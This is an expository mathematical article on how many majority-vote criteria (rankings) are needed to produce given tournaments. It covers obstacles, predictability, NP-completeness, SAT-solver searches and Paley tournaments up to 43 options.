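Papers on the subject usually quote Stearns's lower bound as 0.55 n/log n, which is higher because it allows ties. Stearns counted patterns in which each pair has three possible results instead of two, so the constant is (ln 3)/2, about 0.55, rather than (ln 2)/2. Applying that figure to tournaments overstates the bound by nearly 60%. Patterns with ties do seem to need more criteria. With 20 options, specifying a pattern with ties takes about 301 bits, but four rankings carry only about 244, so some of these patterns need more than four criteria. They need at least six, because the minimum for a pattern with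 ties is always even.

Together, the count and Erdös and Moser's result show that the number of criteria needed for the hardest tournaments on n options grows in proportion to n/log n. The constant of proportionality is between 0.35 and the enormous figure in their proof. For patterns with ties, Erdös and Moser wrote that they couldn't even show that the constant was above (ln 3)/2.

### What this means for experiments

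The number of options limits how many criteria an observer can prove an agent has. By Fiol's bound, 99 criteria can produce every tournament on 105 options. To prove that an agent has at least 101, an observer would need at least 106 options, which make 5,565 pairs. The number needed may be much higher, since Bachmeier and colleagues' count guarantees a tournament that needs more than 21 criteria only once there are 283 options.

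Even then, the agent's choices would have to form one of the tournaments that require many criteria, and having many criteria doesn't ensure that. If 101 criteria mostly agree, the majority may follow a ranking, and a single criterion could have produced the same choices.

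## Eight options and the first patterns three criteria cannot produce

Three criteria can produce every tournament on seven or fewer options, but not every tournament on eight. An agent's choices can therefore prove that it has more than three criteria only if they cover at least eight options. Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger (2013), in *Realizing Small Tournaments Through Few Permutations*, established both facts by computer. They found three rankings that produce each of the 456 tournaments on seven options. Smaller tournaments needed no separate check, because each is part of a seven-option tournament, and deleting options from the rankings leaves the arcs between the remaining options unchanged.

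There are 6,880 tournaments on eight options, counting two tournaments as the same if renaming the options turns one into the other. Three criteria cannot produce 96 of these, but five criteria can produce all 96.

### An obstacle made of 20 arcs

The 96 tournaments share 20 arcs, which come from an earlier example in Shepardson and Tovey's *Smallest tournaments not realizable by 2/3-majority voting* (2009). With the options named A to H, the arcs are as follows.

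| Option | Beats |
| --- | --- |
| A | C, D |
| B | D, E |
| C | E, F |
| D | E, F, G |
| E | A, G, H |
| F | A, B, G |
| G | B, C, H |
| H | D, F |

The other eight pairs can go either way, so an observer who suspects this pattern needs to check only 20 of the 28 pairs. There are 256 ways to complete the tournament, but only 96 of them are still different after renaming the options.

No ranking agrees with more than 13 of the 20 arcs, so three rankings give at most 39 agreements in total. A majority of three criteria is two, so each arc needs at least two agreements and the 20 arcs need at least 40. Three criteria therefore cannot produce this pattern.

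To see why 13 is the limit, take these 13 cycles:

- A → C → E → A
- A → C → F → A
- A → D → E → A
- A → D → F → A
- B → D → F → B
- B → D → G → B
- B → E → G → B
- C → E → G → C
- C → F → G → C
- D → E → H → D
- D → G → H → D
- F → G → H → F
- B → E → H → F → B

A ranking must disagree with at least one arc in each of the 13 cycles. Each of the 20 arcs belongs to exactly two of these cycles, so counting disagreements cycle by cycle counts each one twice. The ranking therefore disagrees with at least 6.5 arcs, which means at least seven, and agrees with at most 13. The ranking A, B, C, H, D, E, F, G disagrees with exactly seven, so the limit of 13 agreements can't be lowered.

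With five criteria there is no shortage. A majority is then three, so the arcs require 60 agreements in total, and five rankings can provide up to 65.

Unequal weights do not help three criteria. A criterion with more than half of the weight would rule out cycles, and without one every arc still needs at least two of the three. Four criteria with unequal weights can produce the pattern, however:

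- 40% of the weight: A, B, C, H, D, E, F, G
- 20%: D, F, G, B, E, A, C, H
- 20%: E, G, C, H, F, A, B, D
- 20%: G, C, E, F, A, B, H, D

The first criterion disagrees with seven of the arcs, but the three lighter criteria all agree with those seven. On each of the other 13 arcs, at least one lighter criterion agrees with the first. Every arc therefore has at least 60% of the weight behind it. So an agent that decides by weighted majority and whose preferences contain the obstacle must have at least four criteria. The minimum rises to five only if the criteria have equal weights.

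The proof also assumes that the record contains no mistakes. Reversing arcs one at a time can turn any tournament into any other, so some single reversal must turn a tournament that three criteria can produce into one that they can't. One mistake in 28 choices can therefore make an agent with three criteria look like an agent with five. An observer who finds the obstacle should repeat those 20 comparisons before drawing any conclusion.

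### The share of tournaments that three criteria can produce

If eight options in a longer list form the obstacle, three criteria can't produce the whole tournament either. Longer lists contain many more sets of eight, so the share of tournaments that three criteria can produce falls quickly. The table uses Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's counts for eight to eleven options.

| Options | Pairs | Tournaments | Producible by three criteria | Share |
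| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 21 | 456 | 456 | 100% |
| 8 | 28 | 6,880 | 6,784 | 98.6% |
| 9 | 36 | 191,536 | 173,862 | 90.8% |
| 10 | 45 | 9,733,056 | 6,902,592 | 70.9% |
| 11 | 55 | 903,753,248 | 382,625,248 | 42.3% |

An agent that tossed a coin for every pair would produce symmetrical tournaments slightly less often than this table implies, but this changes the shares by less than 1.5 percentage points. Such an agent would look like a three-criterion agent about nine times out of ten with nine options, and about four times out of ten with eleven. Finding three rankings that fit an agent's choices among nine options is therefore very weak evidence that the agent has three criteria, or any criteria. With 20 options, the chance that three rankings would fit the coin-tossing agent's choices is at most one in 650, based on the count in the previous section.

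At nine options, the original obstacle still appears in 16,620 of the 17,674 tournaments that three criteria can't produce. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found 40 further obstacles, and each of the other 1,054 tournaments contains at least one of them.

### Predictability as a game

The counting proof weighted every arc of the obstacle equally. A more general version lets some arcs count more than others, and it leads back to predictability, the largest fraction of the total weight that some collection of weighted rankings can put in support of every arc at once. Shepardson and Tovey introduced this measure and calculated it by treating it as a two-player game.

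Alice picks an arc of the tournament. Bob, who doesn't know which arc, ranks all the options. He wins if his ranking agrees with Alice's arc.

If Bob always named the same ranking, Alice could pick an arc that it reverses, so Bob does better to choose among several rankings at random. With his probabilities as weights, his chance of winning against a particular arc is the total weight of the rankings that agree with it. His guaranteed chance of winning is therefore the support of the weakest arc. The highest chance he can guarantee by choosing his probabilities well is the tournament's predictability.

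Alice can randomise too. Bob's chance of winning with any ranking is the total probability Alice has placed on the arcs it agrees with, so her choice of probabilities sets an upper limit on his chance. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest limit Alice can set equals the highest chance of winning Bob can guarantee.

For a three-option cycle, Alice picks each arc with probability 1/3. Any ranking Bob picks agrees with at most two of the three arcs, so he wins at most 2/3 of the time. He can guarantee 2/3 by choosing at random among Condorcet's three rankings. For the eight-option obstacle, Alice picks each of the 20 arcs with probability 1/20, which limits Bob to winning 13/20 of the time. He can also guarantee 13/20.

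The game gives a test for any number of criteria. If an odd number k of equally weighted criteria produces a tournament, at least (k + 1)/2 of them support each arc. The predictability must therefore be at least

(k + 1)/(2k)

The smallest possible majority is 2/3 for three criteria, 3/5 for five and 4/7 for seven. The obstacle's value of 13/20, or 0.65, is below the 2/3 needed for three criteria but above the 3/5 needed for five.

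In 1990, Itzhak Gilboa found a tournament on 54 options with a predictability below 2/3 and asked whether a smaller one existed. Shepardson and Tovey answered with their eight-option example and proved that no tournament on fewer options falls below 2/3. The 40 obstacles at nine options also fall slightly below 2/3. Among the tournaments that lack the original obstacle, the most common predictability is 15/23, so three rankings can reach at most 45 where they need 46, again one short.

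### Ten-option tournaments that pass the test and still fail

Shepardson and Tovey asked whether the condition works in reverse, so that a predictability of at least (k + 1)/(2k) would guarantee that k criteria are enough. This holds for three criteria with up to nine options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found that it fails with ten options, where exactly 1,013 tournaments have a predictability of 2/3 but cannot come from three criteria.

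The two requirements differ because Bob can spread his probabilities over as many rankings as he likes, while three equally weighted criteria must put exactly a third of the weight on each of three rankings. For each of the 1,013 tournaments, some six rankings put four votes out of six behind every arc. That is a share of 2/3, as the condition requires. But no three rankings put two votes out of three behind every arc. Five criteria are enough in all these cases, because removing any one of the six rankings leaves every arc with at least three votes out of five. (On eleven options there is a tournament for which even six rankings are too few to reach 2/3 on every arc. It takes nine.)

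These 1,013 exceptions make up about one in 2,800 of the ten-option tournaments that three criteria can't produce, so an observer can detect nearly all such tournaments from their predictability. Of the exceptions, 1,009 have no symmetry. If the predictability is below 2/3, Alice's probabilities are a short proof that three criteria aren't enough, and anyone can check it by arithmetic, but if it is exactly 2/3, no choice of probabilities can prove this, and the observer needs another argument or an exhaustive search.

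### Nine-option choices that force the criteria to agree

An observer usually can't tell from the choices whether a vote was unanimous, as with B and C in the first section's four-option example.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found 254 nine-option tournaments that three criteria can produce only if all three agree on at least one pair. In 240 of these, the criteria must all agree on one particular pair, and in two they must agree on two particular pairs. In the other 12, they must agree on at least one of three or four pairs, but it doesn't have to be any particular one. No tournament with eight or fewer options has this property. With ten options, 89,686 tournaments have it, about 1.3% of those that three criteria can produce.

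Suppose the arc X → Y is forced, meaning that all three criteria must rank X above Y. The arc can't belong to a three-option cycle, because three criteria always split two to one on every arc of such a cycle. Every criterion must also rank some option between X and Y. If a criterion ranked them next to each other, swapping them there would change only the vote on that pair, from three–nil to two–one. The tournament would stay the same, so the arc would not be forced. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan prove the stronger requirement that at least three options lose to X and beat Y.

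The nine-option tournaments have 244 forced arcs, and reversing the agent's choice on any one of them gives a tournament that three criteria can't produce. Four ten-option tournaments are exceptions to this pattern.

So an observer can sometimes tell from choices alone that an agent's criteria agree about something, which is never possible from a single three-option cycle. But the observer must already know that there are exactly three criteria. In their later paper, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show that five criteria can produce every tournament on up to 12 options with a three-to-two vote on every arc. If the agent might have five criteria, the same nine-option record no longer shows that they agree unanimously on any pair.

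### How to test a particular tournament

Two criteria tie wherever they disagree, so the only tournaments they can produce are rankings. A test for two criteria is therefore mostly useful for records that contain ties, but it is also the first step towards a test for three.

The test comes from a 1941 result by Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller, which Bachmeier and colleagues restate for majority voting. The arcs must be transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. It must also be possible to give every tied pair a direction so that these new arcs are transitive among themselves. One criterion then ranks the options by the original arcs plus the new ones, and the other by the original arcs plus the new ones reversed. A computer can check both conditions quickly.

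For three criteria, Bachmeier and colleagues add a tie-breaker. Three criteria can produce a tournament exactly when we can divide its arcs into two groups with the following properties:

- The first group is transitive.
- The second group contains no cycle, and we could redirect its arcs to make it transitive.

Two of the criteria agree on the first group and disagree on the second, where the third criterion decides. In the four-option example, criteria 1 and 2 rank the options A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A. They agree on B → C, B → D and C → D, which are transitive. They disagree on the three pairs that include A. Criterion 3 settles those as D → A, A → B and A → C. These contain no cycle, and reversing D → A makes them transitive.

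This test is simple to state but slow to carry out, because the 28 arcs among eight options can be divided in about 268 million ways.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan use a faster method that considers only three options at a time. We label each arc with the number of the criterion that disagrees with it, or with 0 if none does. Three criteria can produce the tournament exactly when some labelling follows these rules:

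- The three arcs of every three-option cycle have the labels 1, 2 and 3, in some order.
- If X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, no criterion disagrees with X → Z alone.
- In the same situation, no criterion disagrees with both X → Y and Y → Z while agreeing with X → Z.

In the four-option example, A → B and A → C have label 2, B → D and C → D have label 3, D → A has label 1, and B → C has label 0. Both three-option cycles contain all three non-zero labels, as the first rule requires.

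The rules are sufficient because they ensure that reversing every arc a criterion disagrees with leaves no three-option cycles. A tournament without such cycles is a ranking, so the result is that criterion's ranking. With this method, a computer needs about 20 microseconds to decide whether three criteria can produce a ten-option tournament, which made it practical to check all 9.7 million.

For larger numbers of criteria, Bachmeier and colleagues translate the question into a Boolean satisfiability problem. Such a problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of statements satisfies a set of logical conditions. Here the statements have the form "criterion 2 ranks A above B". One set of conditions makes each criterion's statements fit a ranking, and another requires a majority of the criteria to agree with each arc. With three criteria and 20 options, there are 570 such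 statements to settle, one for each criterion and pair. A general-purpose program called a SAT solver then either finds suitable rankings or establishes that there are none. (Eggermont and colleagues had expressed the same conditions as equations and inequalities in variables that can be only 0 or 1.)

The translation is fast in practice. On random eight-option tournaments, trying the divisions of the arcs one by one averaged 530 seconds, while the SAT solver took less than a tenth of a second. With 100 options, the solver averaged 12.5 seconds. Random tournaments of that size may be easy cases, though, because they almost certainly contain the eight-option obstacle.

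An observer can sometimes make the problem smaller before running any program. If all the options in a group have the same results against every option outside it, as may happen with near-duplicates, the observer can test the group separately and replace it with a single option in the full tournament. The McGarvey number of the original tournament is the larger of the McGarvey numbers of the group and the reduced tournament.

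### Why no quick test works for every tournament

Bachmeier and colleagues left open how hard the problem becomes for three or more criteria as the number of options grows. *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (Brandt and Frank, November 2026) settled this. It proves that deciding whether three criteria can produce a tournament is NP-complete, and that the same is true for every larger fixed number of criteria if the record may contain ties. Checking three proposed rankings against a tournament is quick. But a method that always decided quickly whether such rankings exist would also give quick solutions to a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. It would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

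The proof starts from a known hard problem in which each variable takes the value 1 or 2, and each of m conditions requires that three particular variables not all have the same value. Brandt and Frank turn each instance of this problem into a tournament on 10m + 7 options that three criteria can produce exactly when the instance has a solution.

Some of the options force one criterion to rank the rest in a largely prescribed order, so it breaks ties between the other two criteria predictably. Those two represent the values 1 and 2, and a variable takes the value of whichever one ranks all of that variable's options above a certain threshold option. Each condition involves three variables and has a group of seven options. Three criteria can produce that group's arcs only if the three variables do not all take the same value. ChatGPT Astra 6.2 found this proof for three criteria, and Claude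 Fable 5.2 extended it to larger numbers of criteria.

The result also means that there are infinitely many obstacles, unless P = NP. If a finite list were complete, a computer could test any tournament fairly quickly by searching it for each obstacle on the list. Finding none of the 41 obstacles that explain every failure on nine options therefore doesn't prove that three criteria are enough for a larger tournament, although finding one does prove that it needs more.

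Two other papers from 2026 show that an observer who knew all three criteria could still have trouble finding the single ranking that best summarises the agent's choices. Both concern Kemeny rankings. A Kemeny ranking is the ranking that disagrees least with a set of criteria, counting disagreements pair by pair. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proves that finding one is hard for three criteria. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) shows that it remains hard when the criteria split two to one on every pair. In that case the Kemeny ranking is also the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the agent's choices.

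## Eleven options with equal numbers of cycles

The number of three-option cycles in a tournament depends only on how many other options each option beats, and these counts reveal little about how many criteria an agent has. More cycles do go with more criteria in some cases. A single criterion produces none, and the eight-option obstacle, which three criteria cannot produce, has at least 13.

### Counting cycles from wins

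If three options don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. If they do form a cycle, none of them does. An option that beats s others is therefore the winner in s(s − 1)/2 triples without a cycle, one for each pair of options that it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cycles:

three-option cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all n options

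In the four-option tournament from the first section, A and B beat two options each, while C and D beat one each. Of the four triples, A wins one outright and B wins another. The other two are the cycles A → B → D → A and A → C → D → A.

Equal wins give the most cycles. Suppose one option beats at least two more options than another does. Moving one win from the stronger to the weaker reduces the number of triples without a cycle, because the stronger option loses more outright wins than the weaker one gains. With an odd number of options, the maximum is therefore reached by a *regular tournament*, in which every option beats the same number of others, (n − 1)/2. The formula then becomes

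(n³ − n)/24

Each of the eleven options beats five others. Of the 165 triples, 11 × 10 = 110 have an outright winner, so the other 55 are cycles.

Every arc of a regular tournament belongs to at least one of these cycles. If X beats Y in an eleven-option regular tournament, Y beats five of the other nine options, and five of those nine beat X. The two groups overlap, and any option in both completes a cycle with X and Y. If three criteria produce the tournament, they must therefore split two to one on every pair, so across the 55 arcs they agree with the tournament exactly 110 times.

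### A tournament that three criteria can produce

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan call one regular tournament on eleven options T*. With the options numbered from 1 to 11, these three criteria produce it:

- Criterion 1: 4, 5, 6, 11, 8, 9, 10, 2, 7, 1, 3
- Criterion 2: 10, 8, 9, 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, 6, 4, 11
- Criterion 3: 3, 7, 11, 1, 2, 6, 4, 5, 9, 10, 8

Criteria 2 and 3 rank 1 above 2, so 1 → 2. Criteria 1 and 2 rank 2 above 7, so 2 → 7. Criteria 1 and 3 rank 7 above 1, so 7 → 1, which completes a cycle.

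Options 4, 5 and 6 form another cycle, and the three criteria rank them in Condorcet's three orders. The same is true of options 8, 9 and 10.

These two triples explain why three criteria are enough. The options in each triple have the same results against every option outside it. Options 4, 5 and 6 all beat 8, 9, 10 and 11 and lose to 1, 2, 3 and 7, while options 8, 9 and 10 all beat 1, 2, 3 and 7 and lose to 4, 5, 6 and 11. As the previous section explained, an observer can test such a group separately and replace it with a single option. Replacing both triples leaves seven options, and three criteria can produce every tournament on seven options.

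### A tournament that just fails

The next example has eleven options, numbered 0 to 10 and arranged in order around a circle. Each option beats the ones that are 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 steps ahead of it, so option 0 beats 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and option 8 beats 9, 10, 0, 1 and 3. A tournament built from a fixed list of steps like this is called a circulant.

Six criteria can produce it with a majority of four to two on every pair:

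- 10, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
- 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 0, 1, 2, 3
- 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 1, 3, 5
- 8, 10, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6
- 2, 5, 8, 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10
- 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8, 0

Each ranking goes around the clock in steps of one, two or three. Any five of the six rankings also produce the tournament, as with the ten-option exceptions in the previous section.

Three are not. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan established this by computer with two different solvers and a separate enumeration. They could not have deduced it from the tournament's predictability, because that is exactly 2/3.

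The failure depends on having all eleven options. If the observer leaves out any one of them, three criteria can produce the agent's choices among the other ten.

### The Paley tournament on eleven options

The Paley tournament uses the same clock face, but its steps are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. These are the nonzero remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 11. For example, 16 leaves 5 and 25 leaves 3.

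All arcs in this tournament are equivalent by symmetry. Multiplying every option's number by one of the five steps, adding a constant, and taking the remainder on division by 11 rearranges the options without changing who beats whom. These rearrangements can turn the arc 0 → 1 into any other arc, so it is enough to count the three-option cycles that contain 0 → 1. The options that lose to 1 and beat 0 are 2, 6 and 10, so every arc belongs to exactly three such cycles.

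A ranking must disagree with at least one arc in each of the 55 cycles. Each arc belongs to three cycles, so 18 disagreements would cover at most 54, and at least 19 are required. A ranking can therefore agree with at most 36 of the 55 arcs, and three rankings give at most 108 agreements. A majority on every arc requires 110, two per arc, so three criteria cannot produce the Paley tournament.

The true limit is slightly lower. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's calculations give a maximum of 35 agreements for one ranking, and so 105 for three. The ranking 2, 0, 3, 1, 6, 4, 7, 5, 8, 9, 10 reaches 35. No tournament on eleven options is further from a ranking, because some ranking always matches at least 35 arcs, according to the entry *Number of consistent arcs in a tournament with n nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

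Five criteria are enough, as they are for every tournament on up to 12 options. The 2017 preprint by Bachmeier and colleagues gives the McGarvey number of this tournament as 3, but the counting argument shows that this is wrong. A later version of the paper gives 5, and Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan repeat the corrected value.

### What the three tournaments have in common

| | T* | Circulant | Paley |
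| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins for each option | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Three-option cycles | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Options in the longest cycle | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Four-option cycles | 203 | 187 | 165 |
| Most arcs that one ranking matches | 38 | at least 39 | 35 |
| Predictability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/11 |
| McGarvey number | 3 | 5 | 5 |

All three tournaments have a cycle through every option. In the circulant and Paley tournaments, 0 → 1 → 2 → … → 10 → 0 is such a cycle, because both lists of steps include 1. In T*, one such cycle is 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 11 → 8 → 9 → 10 → 7 → 1. An observer who recorded only each option's number of wins, the number of three-option cycles and the length of the longest cycle could not tell the three tournaments apart.

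Counts of longer cycles can still differ. *maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments* (1965) points out that the number of wins each option has determines the number of three-option cycles, but not the number of four-option sets that have a cycle through all four. Here, T* has the most four-option cycles but needs the fewest criteria, contrary to the original idea.

### How often regular tournaments need five criteria

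There are 1,223 regular tournaments on eleven options, again ignoring differences in naming. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan tested them all. Three criteria can produce 48 of them, and the other 1,175 need five.

So the original idea is partly true. Three criteria can produce only about 4% of these regular tournaments, compared with 42% of all tournaments on eleven options. Choices with the maximum number of cycles are therefore more likely to need five criteria than choices picked at random from all eleven-option tournaments. But this is only a tendency, and it can fail badly in both directions.

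A tournament with few cycles can need five criteria. Adding three options to an eight-option tournament that contains the obstacle creates no new cycles if the added options lose to all eight and the agent ranks them consistently among themselves. The enlarged tournament therefore has at most 20 three-option cycles, the maximum for eight options, but still needs five criteria. T* also has eleven options and has 55 such cycles, but it needs only three criteria.

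Conversely, three criteria can produce the maximum number of cycles for any odd number of options. Place the options around a circle and let each beat the half of the others that come next. With eleven options, this means that each beats the next five, and these criteria produce the tournament:

- 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
- 5, 10, 4, 9, 3, 8, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0
- 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

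The same pattern works for larger odd numbers of options. With 101 options, three criteria of this kind produce 42,925 three-option cycles, the most a tournament of that size can have. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan prove more generally that three criteria can produce any tournament in which, for every option, there are no cycles among the options it beats and none among the options that beat it.

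### What does separate them

The overlap between cycles matters more than their number. In the Paley tournament, each arc belongs to exactly three cycles, so a ranking can't break many of them by disagreeing with a few well-chosen arcs. In the circulant, an arc of four or six steps belongs to four cycles, while an arc of one or two steps belongs to only two. A ranking that disagrees mainly with arcs of four or six steps can break all 55 cycles with fewer disagreements than in the Paley tournament. The ranking 0, 1, 2, …, 10 disagrees with only 16 arcs.

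Three criteria need 110 agreements in total, so at least one of them must match 37 arcs or more. No ranking matches that many arcs of the Paley tournament, so it needs more than three criteria. The best ranking for the circulant matches more arcs than the best ranking for T* does, but the circulant still needs five criteria, so a tournament that is closer to a ranking does not always need fewer criteria.

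The three-option cycles can understate a tournament's distance from a ranking, which is the fewest arcs that must be reversed to reach one. In every tournament on up to ten options, this distance equals the fewest arcs that together include at least one from each three-option cycle. Milosz, Hamel and Pierrot conjectured in 2018 that the same holds for every tournament that three criteria can produce. T* is a counterexample because 16 arcs can include one from each of its 55 three-option cycles, but turning it into a ranking takes 17 reversals.

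Predictability is better than the best single ranking at identifying which tournaments three criteria can produce. It is 2/3 for exactly 49 of the 1,223 regular tournaments on eleven options and lower for the rest. Those 49 are the 48 that three criteria can produce and the circulant, which is the only one an observer using predictability alone would misclassify.

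## Twenty-three options and patterns beyond five criteria

Five equally weighted criteria can produce every tournament on up to 12 options. An experiment with 12 or fewer options therefore can't show that an agent deciding by majority has more than five criteria. The smallest tournaments known to need more than five have 22 options, and nobody knows whether any with 13 to 21 options do. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan established both limits in September 2026. Their work on the upper limit began with a larger relative of the eleven-option Paley tournament in the previous section.

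### The Paley tournament on seven options

A Paley tournament has q options, where q is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The options are numbered 0 to q − 1 around a circle, and each beats the others whose distance ahead, in steps, equals the remainder when some square number is divided by q. For q = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so each option beats the ones 1, 2 and 4 steps ahead.

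| Option | Beats |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 0 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 1 |
| 5 | 6, 0, 2 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 3 |

The condition on q ensures that every pair has exactly one winner. Option 3 is three steps ahead of option 0, and option 0 is four steps ahead of option 3. Option 3 beats option 0 because four is on the list and three isn't. With five options, the list would be 1 and 4, and neighbours would beat each other because one step forward is the same as four steps back.

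Alon, Brightwell and colleagues (2006), in *Dominating sets in k-majority tournaments*, give three rankings that produce the seven-option tournament. In the numbering used here they are:

- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 0
- 5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3
- 6, 3, 0, 4, 1, 5, 2

In every Paley tournament with q options, each option beats half of the others, and any two options both beat exactly (q − 3)/4 of the others. With seven options, that number is one. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan call a tournament with these properties *doubly regular*.

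### Six weeks without an answer

In the 23-option Paley tournament, each option beats those 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 or 18 steps ahead. The best ranking agrees with 161 of the 253 arcs, so five rankings can supply up to 805 agreements. A majority of three on every arc needs only 759, so predictability can't rule out five criteria here. This count doesn't show whether any five rankings can distribute their agreements so that every arc gets at least three.

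Bachmeier and colleagues ran their SAT solver on this problem for six weeks without getting an answer. On random tournaments with 23 options, the same program took an average of 19 seconds. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan attribute the difference to symmetry. There are 253 ways to rearrange the options without changing which option beats which, and 120 orders in which to list five criteria, so a solver can reach the same dead end in 30,360 equivalent forms.

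Random tournaments of this size are also easier because many different sets of five rankings produce them. An agent that tossed a coin for each of the 253 pairs would therefore usually look as if it had five criteria or fewer.

### Placing one option at a time

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan wrote a search that builds the rankings by inserting one option at a time. The seven-option tournament with three criteria shows how it works. Start with options 0, 1 and 3, which form the cycle 0 → 1 → 3 → 0. The criteria must rank these three in Condorcet's orders:

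- 0, 1, 3
- 1, 3, 0
- 3, 0, 1

Now insert option 2, which should lose to 0 and 1 and beat 3. Each ranking has four places for it, which makes 64 combinations, but only five of them give the right majorities. One of the five is:

- 0, 2, 1, 3
- 1, 2, 3, 0
- 3, 0, 1, 2

The program tries each possible placement of an option in turn, then inserts another option, and abandons an attempt as soon as some remaining option cannot be placed. For this tournament it finds exactly seven sets of three rankings, which the tournament's symmetries map onto one another. An observer who knew that the agent had three equally weighted criteria could therefore narrow the agent's rankings to these seven sets.

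For the 23-option tournament, the search starts with five options, each of which beats two of the other four. Five criteria can produce the choices among them in 8,031 ways, ignoring the order in which we list the criteria.

Symmetry removes about two-thirds of these starting points. If the option a criterion ranks first beats the one it ranks second, a symmetry of the tournament can map that pair to any other pair in which the first beats the second. The same is true of pairs in which the second beats the first. So if any solution exists, there is one in which some criterion begins with one of two particular pairs. Only 2,591 starting points are compatible with that.

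Starting from each of these, the program inserts the other 18 options one at a time, always choosing the one with the fewest possible places. It never reaches five complete rankings. The search examined about 11 billion partial solutions and took 34 hours of processor time.

The search gives every criterion one vote, so it doesn't rule out five criteria with unequal weights. Five unequal criteria can sometimes produce patterns that five equal ones can't, just as four unequal criteria could produce the eight-option obstacle.

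### Checking the result by machine

A bug in the search could have made it miss a solution, so Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved the result again in a form that a separate program could check. This time they began with six options, which gave 3,414,729 starting points, or 343,896 after using symmetry. A SAT solver ruled out each of these and recorded a step-by-step proof. A checking program that shares no code with the solver confirmed every step.

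Another machine-checked proof shows that the list of starting points is complete. People still have to check two short arguments, one about symmetry and one showing that fixing the order of the criteria is safe. Solving and checking the cases took about 22 hours on eleven cores of a laptop.

### From 23 options to 22

Five criteria can't produce the 23-option Paley tournament, but if we remove any one option, they can produce what remains. Five criteria also can't produce any of the other 36 doubly regular tournaments on 23 options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan removed one option from some of these 36 and got eight 22-option tournaments that five criteria still can't produce. They got a ninth by reversing one arc in one of the eight. For two of the nine, they produced machine-checked proofs that five criteria aren't enough.

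The most symmetrical example joins two copies of the eleven-option Paley tournament. We label one copy's options x0 to x10 and the other's y0 to y10, and count steps around a circle of eleven.

- Each x option beats the x options that are 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 steps ahead.
- Each y option beats the y options that are 2, 6, 7, 8 or 10 steps ahead.
- Each x option beats the y options that are 2, 6, 7, 8 or 10 steps ahead, and loses to the other six.

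An observer who saw this pattern would need all 22 options to prove that the agent has more than five equal criteria. Removing any option, from this tournament or any of the other eight, leaves choices that five criteria can produce.

Some tournament on 21 options, or even 13, could still need more than five criteria. In the first version of their paper, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan conjectured that 23 was the smallest number of options for which this happens, but they then found 22-option examples that refuted it. They have since looked for smaller examples by removing options from the doubly regular tournaments. They settled 1,192 of the 4,108 cases with 21 options and all 28,724 cases with 20, and five criteria were enough in every settled case. But there are about 3 × 10⁴³ tournaments on 21 options, and these searches covered only a few families.

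The lower limit is more secure because it covers every case. Five criteria are enough for all of the roughly 154 billion tournaments on 12 options. To check this, the researchers took the 904 million tournaments on 11 options and considered all 2,048 ways of adding a twelfth option to each. They could skip about half of the work because reversing every arc and every ranking turns a solution for one tournament into a solution for its reverse.

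### Forty-three options and almost no room to disagree

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan had already ruled out five criteria for the 43-option Paley tournament, using a different argument. It has 903 arcs, and no ranking agrees with more than 543 of them. Five rankings can therefore supply at most 2,715 agreements, only six more than the 2,709 needed for a majority on every arc.

So the five rankings fall short of the 543 maximum by at most six in total. If four each fell short by two or more, the total would be at least eight. At least two must therefore each agree with 542 or 543 arcs.

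The tournament's 3,311 three-option cycles further restrict those two rankings. Any ranking disagrees with either one or two arcs of a cycle. At most two of the five criteria can disagree with each arc, so a cycle has at most six disagreements in total. Each of the five criteria accounts for at least one, so at most one criterion can disagree with two arcs of the same cycle.

A computer found more than 1.6 billion rankings that agree with 542 or 543 arcs. It then looked for two that never break the rule about cycles, using symmetry to skip equivalent comparisons. There were none, so five criteria can't produce the tournament.

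This argument depends on a lucky feature of the number 43. The next table shows how many agreements five rankings have to spare in other Paley tournaments.

| Options | Arcs | Most arcs one ranking matches | Agreements to spare | Can five criteria produce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 7 | yes |
| 11 | 55 | 35 | 10 | yes |
| 19 | 171 | 107 | 22 | yes |
| 23 | 253 | 161 | 46 | no |
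| 31 | 465 | 285 | 30 | no |
| 43 | 903 | 543 | 6 | no |
| 47 | 1,081 | 658 | 47 | unknown |

The 23-option tournament has 46 to spare, which allows far too many combinations of rankings for this method. The newer search handles both sizes and takes less time for 43 options than for 23, because the extra arcs let it detect dead ends sooner.

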